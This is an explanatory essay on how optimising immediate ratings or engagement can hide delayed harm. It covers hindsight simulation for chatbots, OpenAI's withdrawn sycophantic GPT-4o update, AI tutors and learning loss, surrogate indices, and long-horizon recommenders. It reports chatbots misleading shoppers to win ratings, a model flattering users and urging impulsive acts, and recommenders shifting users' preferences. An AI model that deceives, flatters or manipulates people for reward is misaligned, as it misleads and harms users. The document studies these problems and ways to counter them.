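A company that looked only at the first rating would judge the two chatbots about equally good and slightly prefer the one that misled people. For that chatbot, the first rating had no detectable correlation with true utility. The human study doesn't show satisfaction and utility diverging during training, because it compares only the finished models.

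### How far hindsight simulation can go

These are small models, and far more capable ones have replaced them. A stronger assistant might be more honest to begin with, or better at persuading people, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

The evaluators in training were also simulated. Liang and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to simulate the customers and the outcomes. They compared the model with people in ten scenarios, and it chose the same store as the majority in all ten. But a simulated evaluator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

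The assistant's answer must also not influence the simulator. If the answer falsely says that a television has 8K and the simulator therefore describes a sharp 8K picture, the false claim earns a high rating again. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. They argue that the simulator's mistakes then give the assistant no incentive to mislead anyone. The method still worked when the weaker Llama 2 simulated the outcomes, although true utility under PPO was 0.12 instead of 0.18.

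This protects against exaggeration but not against every way of exploiting the simulator. If the simulator wrongly assumes that refurbished televisions never break, an assistant can earn high ratings by steering customers towards them without making any false claim. In the shopping task, the feature table shows whether a product is suitable, but no such table exists for deciding whether to leave a job. Liang and colleagues also accept that a simple query may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages.

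An evaluator who sees only part of the outcome can still reward a misleading answer. In one failure case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A had them. The customer bought A, for a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81, and had no reason to complain because it had the racks. Showing evaluators the facts about all three products would reveal that B had them too, but real customers rarely see those facts.

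### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, ran into trouble with immediate ratings in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

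The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a frank answer 10 points and a flattering one 8, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9. If clicks make up 30% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, at 8.5 to 8.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 8.4 to 8.

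OpenAI's checks before the launch had the same weakness. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in a live trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

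This account fits the shopping results, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI described it as an early assessment and its posts report no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks. The flattery itself showed early. Testers sensed a problem before the launch, and OpenAI recognised it within two days of completing the rollout, so a better immediate test might have caught it. The later effects were on people whose doubts or impulses the model encouraged, and the posts give no figures on those effects.

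OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would revise its feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has since measured sycophancy in real use, and Simon Willison quoted the results on his weblog in May 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude pushed back and kept its position when challenged, so pleasing the user couldn't improve its score. But it didn't measure what people did after the conversation.

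Asking people later whether they are satisfied would capture more consequences, but only the ones they notice. Someone may never learn that a different answer would have served them better, or that they have lost a skill.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found a loss of this kind in a field experiment at a Turkish high school. The researchers gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of help with mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

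The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three groups. One practised with only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat interface like ChatGPT's. The third had GPT Tutor, which knew the correct solutions and had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives these results on a scale from 0 to 1:

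| Group | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | +0.137 (48% higher) | −0.054 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | +0.361 (127% higher) | −0.004 (no clear difference) |

Students who used GPT Base scored higher in practice than students who used textbooks, but lower on the exam. The data are compatible with an exam loss of anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The GPT Base students didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the loss.

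Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. Its logical errors sharply lowered practice scores but had no clear additional effect on the matching exam problems, which suggests that bad answers weren't the main reason for the lower exam scores.

Counting exam scores as well as practice scores wouldn't necessarily correct the choice of tool. If the two had equal weight, GPT Base would still come out ahead, because it raises the practice score by 0.137 and lowers the exam score by 0.054. The loss would outweigh the gain only if it recurred in at least three exams. A teacher would probably object to adding the scores this way, since the purpose of practice is to learn. But the practice and the exam both counted towards students' final grades, so a student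 who wanted good grades had a reason to ask for answers.

### Newer trials

Three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults found the same pattern. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some participants use GPT-5 on a series of problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. Pay didn't depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for wrong ones, so a skipped problem mostly meant that the participant had given up.

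| Experiment | Correct without help: after AI use, never had AI | Skipped: after AI use, never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. In total, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment screened people with a test before any help was available, and the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

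How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they did later. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

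Participants took all these tests within minutes of getting help. Liu, Christian and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it grow or fade. Evidence on longer use is harder to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a before-and-after study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, which raised concerns about lost skill but couldn't separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same period.

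Other trials found a loss of skill in some settings but not in others. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI came away understanding an unfamiliar code library less well, and one by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss of skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people did better at a game while they had AI help. Afterwards, they held 0.25 more discs per game than people who had played without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it.

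Results achieved with help can mislead about what someone can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured this with logic puzzles. People who had used AI later solved 0.22 fewer puzzle items per minute on their own than their assisted results suggested, while those who had worked alone solved 0.15 more per minute than before. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so the AI may not account for the whole difference.

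AI help can also improve later performance if its designers aim for that. In a five-month Python course in Taipei, all students had the same AI tutor, but only some received practice problems that an algorithm chose to suit them. That group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, according to the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*. Because every student had the tutor, the trial can't show whether having it was better than having none. The Hechinger Report notes that the March 2026 draft paper had not yet been peer-reviewed.

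The longest trial found no harm from an AI tutor that withholds answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly chosen grades used the online practice platform Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year than those of grades that kept their usual lessons, which is about the gain from practice on the platform without AI.

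Few students used the tutor much, however. The median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. The trial therefore can't show what heavy use of such a tutor would do, and it didn't test one that simply gives answers. But it suggests that a company that judges its tutor by how often students use it, or how they rate each reply, has a reason to let it give the answer, which is what the Turkish students most often asked for.

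## Estimating a late harm from early measurements

The trial in Tennessee took two years, but a company that updates its AI tutor every week can't wait that long to learn whether this week's version helps students. A one-year outcome for a system that changes daily arrives 365 versions later, and by then its users may have moved house, changed jobs or tried a competitor. Developers therefore try to forecast the late outcome from measurements they can take within days.

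### Delay, noise and attribution

Suppose a change to a news feed lowers the share of users who are still active after a year from 50% to 49.8%, a relative drop of 0.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

users in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, σ is 0.5, so the experiment needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.002², or 1 million users per group. If the same change raises clicks over two weeks from 100 to 102 per user, with a standard deviation of 100, then 40,000 users per group are enough. Clicks give an answer 50 weeks sooner with a twenty-fifth of the users.

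Random assignment can show that a change caused a difference, but only if the company keeps the two groups apart for the whole year. Few experiments last that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. According to the report, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months.

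Training a recommender on late outcomes is harder still, because it requires working out which recommendations contributed to the outcome. A user who sees 400 videos a day and leaves after a year has seen 146,000.

### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one forecast:

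1. Take past data that contain people's early measurements S, their background characteristics X and their late outcome Y. Learn from these data to predict Y from S and X.
2. Run a new experiment and record S and X for everyone in it.
3. Use the prediction to fill in each person's missing late outcome.
4. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treated group.

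If there is one surrogate, S, and the late outcome has a straight-line relationship to it with slope β, the forecast effect is β times the difference in S between the groups. The prediction stands in for outcomes that haven't been observed yet, as bootstrapping at the end of a training episode uses a value estimate in place of later rewards.

The key assumption is called surrogacy. Writing W for whether a person received the treatment, it is

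$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

The method assumes that once we know someone's early measurements and background, knowing whether they were treated doesn't help us predict their late outcome. It also assumes comparability, meaning that early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in the past data as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues point out that we can't test these assumptions with the available data, because the experiment lacks the late outcome (Y) and the past data lack treatment status (W).

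Surrogacy can fail even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose each extra daily click in past data is associated with two more weeks of membership but causes only one of them. The other week appears because keen users both click more and stay longer. If a change makes everyone click once more a day, it adds one week of membership, but the surrogate index forecasts two. If clicking shortened membership, the forecast could have the wrong sign. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) also describes this danger.

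Early measurements also can't capture the whole effect of a permanent change, such as a redesigned feed, because the change keeps affecting users after the measurements end. Sigerson and colleagues note that such changes violate the classical surrogacy assumption by definition.

### When the surrogate rises and the outcome falls

Suppose a change to a news feed raises clicks by 2%. In past data, each 1% rise in clicks went with 0.3% more retention, so the index forecasts a gain of 0.6%. But the extra clicks came from misleading headlines, which also annoy readers and directly cut retention by 1%. The true effect is

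$$0.3 \times 2\% - 1\% = -0.4\%$$

This is an example of the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines its main form as a case where a treatment raises the surrogate but lowers the outcome, even though raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average. This can happen even when clicks and retention are strongly correlated, because the correlation doesn't measure the annoyance.

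*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- People with higher values of the surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so that at every level at least as many treated as untreated people exceed it.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

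The misleading headlines break the last condition. A redesign could break the second by leading heavy users to click ten more times a week and light users to click two fewer times. With equal numbers of each, average weekly clicks rise by four. But if heavy users would have stayed anyway and light users leave when they find less to click on, the company loses users. A forecast that treats every click alike would wrongly predict higher retention, even though the redesign affects retention only through clicks.

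Optimising the surrogate makes the paradox more likely. Suppose a team has 100 possible changes. Ninety offer better articles, which raise clicks by 1% and retention by 0.3%. The other ten use misleading headlines, which raise clicks by more but lower retention by 0.4%. A change picked at random raises retention by 0.23% on average, but a change picked for the most clicks lowers it by 0.4%. A ranking algorithm that maximises clicks searches through far more than 100 options, so it is even more likely to find ones that raise clicks but lower retention.

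One workshop participant used notifications as an example of this. A company might notice that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer reflect the interest that used to bring people back.

Using several surrogates can help. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a clickbait advert gets many clicks but few purchases. An index that also includes time spent on the seller's website is less likely to overestimate the advert's value. The additional measurement doesn't remove the problem, because an optimiser can also learn to keep people on a website without interesting them in the product.

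### How well forecasts have matched long experiments

Athey and colleagues tested the index on nine years of data from participants in a Californian job-training programme of the late 1980s. They fitted the prediction to data from three other places in the state and applied it to Riverside, where the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) |
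|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Anyone who assumed that the effect over the first six quarters would last would have estimated nearly twice the true figure, while the index came close. But decision-makers at the time wouldn't have known that six quarters of data were enough and one was far too few. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have already matched long-term results for similar programmes.

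*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same launch decision for about 95% of the 1,098 variants tested. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the forecast, 79% had a significantly positive result at 63 days. The forecast identified 65% of all variants with such a result. These figures imply that only about one variant in ten qualified for launch at 63 days, so never launching anything would have matched the 63-day decision about 90% of the time.

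Relying on the forecast would not have led to the launch of any variant with a significantly negative 63-day result, which is more reassuring. But that result was a daily average over all 63 days, including the 14 days used to forecast it. It could not have shown a harm that began after day 63.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covers a longer period. With more than a month of data, its forecasts of a treatment's effect on revenue over 18 months were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue. Rules for choosing whom to treat performed similarly whether they were based on forecast or actual revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little power to detect a difference.

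Most workshop participants thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. The exceptions they named included changes to content quality and aggressive ways of making money from games. Sigerson and colleagues cite two cases involving content quality:

- Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users.
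- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or similar to tabloids. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

High agreement between early and late results in a company's ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that they will agree for a change that promotes sensational videos. An algorithm that maximises engagement is also likely to find such changes. Sigerson and colleagues add that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop, so the claim that reversals are rare rests largely on the experience of people who work at these companies.

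Newer studies report that the assumptions often fail. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used the first 20 days of experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to forecast effects on day 55. Their data from 196 experiments violated both surrogacy and comparability. They instead found past experiments whose early effects followed a similar course, and used those to estimate how early effects relate to late ones. This predicted late effects better than the surrogate methods they tested, although those were simplified versions that used daily averages instead of data on individual users.

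It can also be hard to notice when a surrogate index fails. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, tested several methods on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check detected the failure in only 11% of the random splits of the data. In another experiment, with nearly 14 million users, the check did detect the failure.

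Chen recommends a correction that uses the people who joined the experiment first, whose late outcomes have already arrived:

$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_{\text{actual, early}} + \lambda\,(\hat\tau_{\text{forecast, all}} - \hat\tau_{\text{forecast, early}})$$

The forecast now only reduces noise, and λ sets how much weight it gets. In the headline example, the early joiners show an actual effect of −0.4%. The forecast is +0.6% both for them and for everyone, so the term in brackets is zero and the estimate is −0.4%. However, the gain in precision is modest, and the team must wait for some late outcomes. The correction fails if early joiners differ from later ones, for example because the effect changes during enrolment.

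### Pinterest's downstream rewards

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing service Pinterest trains its ranking models on surrogates for retention. The researchers first looked for behaviour that comes before a lasting rise in use. Among users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers then used a model to screen roughly 1,000 measures of what users had done on the day between those two periods.

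In the screening, days with unusually many clicks on Pins, the service's posts, seemed to predict more use later. But the relationship turned negative when the researchers divided clicks by the number of Pins shown, which suggests that the raw count mostly measured how much people were browsing. Saving Pins and moving from one Pin to related ones predicted more use with or without this adjustment.

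From these results they built three kinds of reward. The first adds up valuable actions later in the session, such as saves and downloads, and discounts them by γ for each step of delay. The second penalises Pins that users open and leave almost at once without doing anything further. The third rewards engagement with subjects outside a user's established interests. For most of these signals, the model learns to predict how likely a Pin is to produce them, and ranks Pins by

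$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x)$$

where p_i(x) is the prediction for signal i and w_i is its weight. The sum also includes immediate actions, and the penalty has a negative weight.

Tests on the home feed ran for three to four weeks on 1.5% of traffic. Rewarding later actions raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by up to 0.36%, and weekly active users by 0.1%. The first version of the penalty, which applied to any Pin that a user left within one second, improved the home feed's overall figures, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less active users. Some of the home feed's gain had also come at the expense of other parts of the app. The team shortened the limit to half a second for less active users. In a month-long test of the new version, the trends were positive for both less active and more active users.

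This is good evidence that surrogates can improve retention over a few weeks and that an average can hide a loss in one group, but it is much weaker evidence about delayed harm. The screening covered only the following two weeks, the main reward stops at the end of the session, and a month-long test can't show what happens after a year.

Retention also measures success for the company rather than the user's welfare, since compulsive use raises it too. Wang and colleagues found that people return sooner after longer sessions, though they acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Under surrogates that favour longer sessions, the extra late-night viewing after the sleep reminders would count as a success.

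### Holdouts, revalidation and surveys

A long holdout keeps a randomly chosen group on the old version for months or years. Revalidation compares a surrogate's forecasts with the late outcomes as they arrive. In a survey, users report whether the service was worth their time.

| Method | What it detects | What it costs | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long holdout | Late effects on anything the company records, whatever their cause | A long wait, and the upkeep of an old version | Harms that the company doesn't record |
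| Repeated revalidation | Surrogates that have stopped working, or that fail for some users | A steady supply of long experiments | New kinds of change, and harm after the last date checked |
| Survey | Regret and dissatisfaction that don't reduce use | Users' time, and many unanswered requests | Harms that users don't notice, and users who have left |

Holdouts are expensive when the change is good. If it is worth €1 a month per user, withholding it from the million users in the earlier calculation costs €12 million over a year. Companies also tend to make other changes while a holdout runs, so the result shows the combined effect of all the changes but not how much each contributed. Even so, the workshop participants concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, and that a few such experiments are enough to check an index.

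Surrogates need revalidation because they go out of date. An index learned from old notification experiments may fail on new ones, and it could be badly wrong about a change to ranking. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a way to score an existing proxy's reliability and find the groups of users for whom it fails. Pinterest's first penalty failed for some groups in this way. But companies usually stop experiments that look bad early on, so they have fewer long records of harmful changes than of good ones. An index may therefore be least tested on the cases that matter most for delayed harm.

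Chance can also make a useless surrogate look good. If one group happens to have a larger share of keen users, both its clicks and its retention will be higher. Across many experiments, this creates a strong relationship between early and late results even if none of the changes had any effect. One remedy that Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

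Surveys can reveal a harm that increases use. If 2% of a million users in each group answer, the 20,000 answers per group are enough to detect a difference of about 0.03 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1. This assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't. The survey's timing also matters, because people may not yet know about the harm when they answer. Ratings of the shopping chatbot fell once buyers learned what they had bought. Surveys can't reveal a loss that people don't notice, like that of the Turkish students who practised with GPT Base.

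Harm can also reach people outside the treated group. Comparing a treated group with a control group gives the full effect only if one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, which Chen explicitly assumes. Suppose misleading headlines lower the well-being of the users who see them by 2 points, and what these users share lowers everyone's by another 3. The treated group loses 5 points and the control group loses 3, so comparing them shows a harm of only 2. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would capture more of the harm, but it leaves far fewer units to compare. People who never use the service, such as someone whom a false headline accuses of a crime, are in neither group. Finding harm to them requires measurements outside the company's own records.

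## How a longer horizon can create new harms

Suppose a company can forecast late outcomes well, or can wait for them, and trains its recommender on a year of reward instead of a single click. The recommender can learn to avoid a harm that would drive users away in month six. It can also learn to change what users like so that they click more in month six. Both behaviors increase the year's total reward, so training doesn't distinguish between them.

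### Conspiracies and clickbait

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each effect. In one, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one gives a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives a reward of +100. If the recommender stops, he goes back to his earlier views.

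This objective adds up rewards according to Bob's preferences at each step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning work this way, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Influencing Bob produces a net loss of 100 over one step, no net gain or loss over two, and a net gain over three or more. By his original preferences, the recommender should never show him conspiracy theories, even after he has come to like them.

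Their other example is clickbait, which raises engagement at first but makes readers lose trust in the recommendations. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose a reader's engagement is worth 2 for an honest headline and 3 for clickbait. Once she has seen any clickbait, it is worth only 1, whatever the site shows her. The table compares always choosing the harmful option with never choosing it:

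| Steps counted | Gain from influencing Bob | Gain from clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +100 | −1 |
| 10 | +800 | −8 |

A one-step objective chooses the clickbait but not the conspiracy theories for Bob, while a three-step objective does the reverse. Similarly, an objective with discounting and no cut-off chooses clickbait when γ is below 0.5 and conspiracy theories when γ is above 0.5. Both choices switch at the same point only because of the numbers chosen for the clickbait. With other numbers, there could be a range of horizons that avoids both harms, or one that leads to both.

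The arithmetic also can't show that influencing Bob is wrong. If the example were about exercise, which Bob hates until he has tried it, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would approve of the same plan with the same rewards. Carroll and colleagues say of their example that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

### What the horizon changes

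Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person. Influence in this sense can be good, as when a tutor gets a child interested in chemistry.

They find that lengthening the horizon can affect these incentives in three ways:

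- It makes more kinds of influence possible. A system can't learn a plan that needs 20 steps if its training never counts more than five.
- It gives influence more time to pay. Changing someone's tastes often costs some reward at first, and a short horizon may end before the gains cover that cost.
- It reveals later costs. The recommender avoids clickbait only if its objective includes the clicks lost when readers stop trusting it.

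Any kind of influence can show some or all of these effects. This helps explain why some earlier researchers recommended short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others recommended longer ones.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a certain class of problems, every best policy permanently switches a person's preferences once the horizon is long enough. These problems have finitely many situations and actions, and each action has a definite result. The person starts with one of two possible sets of preferences, and the system can reach an action that switches them to the other set for good. The switch must also let the system earn a higher long-run average reward, by some fixed margin, than it ever could without it.

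A longer horizon can favor changing a user's tastes because the initial loss of clicks happens once, while the later gains add up. Suppose the change loses 50 clicks at first and then brings one extra click every 20 days. The gains make up for the loss after 1,000 days. With a daily discount factor γ and no cut-off, the change increases total discounted clicks when γ is above roughly 0.999.

So "long enough" may be longer than any horizon a company uses, and the theorem doesn't establish how often such a margin exists. Its conditions also exclude people who change back, such as Bob, who returns to his earlier views when the recommender stops. Influencing him is still worthwhile for the recommender after three steps, so the conditions are sufficient for an influence incentive but not necessary.

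### YouTube and longer horizons

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to Carroll and colleagues, who cite a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen about its recommender. In the same year, a team from Google, YouTube and the University of Texas published a method for training recommenders over longer horizons. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, SlateQ, which makes reinforcement learning practical for systems that recommend several items at once. Boutilier, a member of the team, describes SlateQ as able to scale to commercial systems in his talk *Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, and mentions a large experiment with YouTube.

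This shows that the clickbait argument had some influence in practice, but not that it reduced clickbait. Higher long-term engagement wouldn't show that either, because engagement can rise when readers keep their trust, as in the clickbait example, or when the user has changed, as Bob has in the conspiracy example.

The same ambiguity affects newer results. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares a recommender trained on the discounted reward of a whole session with others trained to predict single responses. The session-trained recommender had the highest estimated return on every measure, but the estimates came from logged behaviour and a model of users' feedback, not a live test. Even if they are right, a higher return could mean either that users were better served or that they had become easier to please.

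### Simulated users and a penalty for changing them

Researchers have mostly used simulated users to study how a long-horizon recommender might change people's tastes, because they need to know what those tastes are. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent each user's taste as a direction on a circle. All users start near 130°. Users with tastes around 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards tastes that they expect their feed to satisfy.

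A recommender trained with a long horizon drove users away from their starting tastes and made their preferences more alike. One trained with a short horizon pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

The researchers then added a penalty. It scores every item three times: by the user's current taste u_t, by the taste u₀ they started with, and by the taste they would have developed with a random feed. The recommender maximises

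$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})\big]$$

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The two added terms define a "safe" range of change. If an item appeals only to someone whom the recommender has already changed, it scores well on the first term and badly on the others. With equal weights, the results were:

| Recommender | Score by current taste (engagement) | Score by original taste | Score by taste after a random feed |
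|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but users with their original tastes would, on average, have got nothing from what it showed them. With the penalty, those users would have benefited on average, but engagement fell by 30%, to slightly below that of the ordinary myopic recommender, so a company paid by the click would lose revenue by adding the penalty.

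The penalised recommender scores better in the last two columns partly because its objective included them. To test whether the method works for a company that can't observe tastes, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from simulated users' past choices, then used it to train and evaluate recommenders. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated that what the unpenalised one showed would score +1.48 by the random-feed tastes, when the true score was −1.83, so a company that checked only whether the estimate was positive would have missed the problem.

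The researchers chose a simulation in which changing users would increase the recommender's reward, and they say that this isn't true of every real setting. The mechanism doesn't depend on this one design, though. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes an experiment by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple Q-learning recommender learned to alter users' political preferences. Their simulated users became more polarised after seeing opposing views, an effect that other researchers had found among real social media users. The field evidence described earlier is mixed on whether deployed recommenders change users in this way.

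The penalty also discourages welcome changes, such as a new taste for jazz. A random feed, used as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, might never have introduced the user to the music.

Judging everything by the person's original preferences would be worse. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie approves of at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps maximising that early approval, it will encourage those patterns even after he might have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this lock-in. They also show that optimising for original preferences can create an incentive to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

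### Hiding the incentive

Krueger and colleagues take another approach, which concerns changes in users or data caused by a system's own behaviour. They call such a change an auto-induced distributional shift. A recommender can improve its results by predicting users better or by causing such a shift, and designers usually want only better predictions. Krueger and colleagues propose choosing a training procedure that doesn't reward the shift, so that the incentive stays hidden from the learner. A designer could then discourage every strategy that relies on manipulating preferences without anticipating each one.

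A myopic objective is meant to remove a recommender's incentive to influence its users, but prisoner's dilemma experiments showed that an outer training loop can bring back this kind of incentive. Suppose a company runs two myopic recommenders for a year. The first leaves users' tastes alone and gets 100 clicks per user each month. The second happens to shift users' tastes towards content that is easy to supply. It gets 98 clicks per user in the first month, and its monthly total then rises by two every month. Over the year, the second gets 1,308 clicks per user and the first gets 1,200. If the company keeps the winner, makes variants of it and repeats the contest, it selects for influence on users, even though each recommender's own training counts only the next click.

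This complicates the advice to run long experiments. A year-long test can reveal delayed harm, but a company that chooses the winner by total clicks in that test has built this kind of outer loop. In a one-month test, the recommender that doesn't change users' tastes would have won.

### Foresight from an overseer

A purely myopic system would still skip the workshop's pump service. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the short horizon while getting the foresight from elsewhere. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the procedure repeats these steps:

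1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. The training procedure adds this approval to the action's immediate reward and updates the agent on that sum alone.
4. The agent takes its next action, but the reward for it doesn't affect how the procedure scores the earlier one.

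Writing r^I for the immediate reward and r^A for the approval, the agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

This resembles the bootstrapping target r + γV(s′), but uses the overseer's forecast instead of a value learned from results. Skipping the pump's service earns an immediate reward of +100. If the overseer expects the €600 repair, they set the approval for skipping at −600, so the agent services the pump. But an overseer who knows nothing about pumps sets it at zero, and the agent skips the service.

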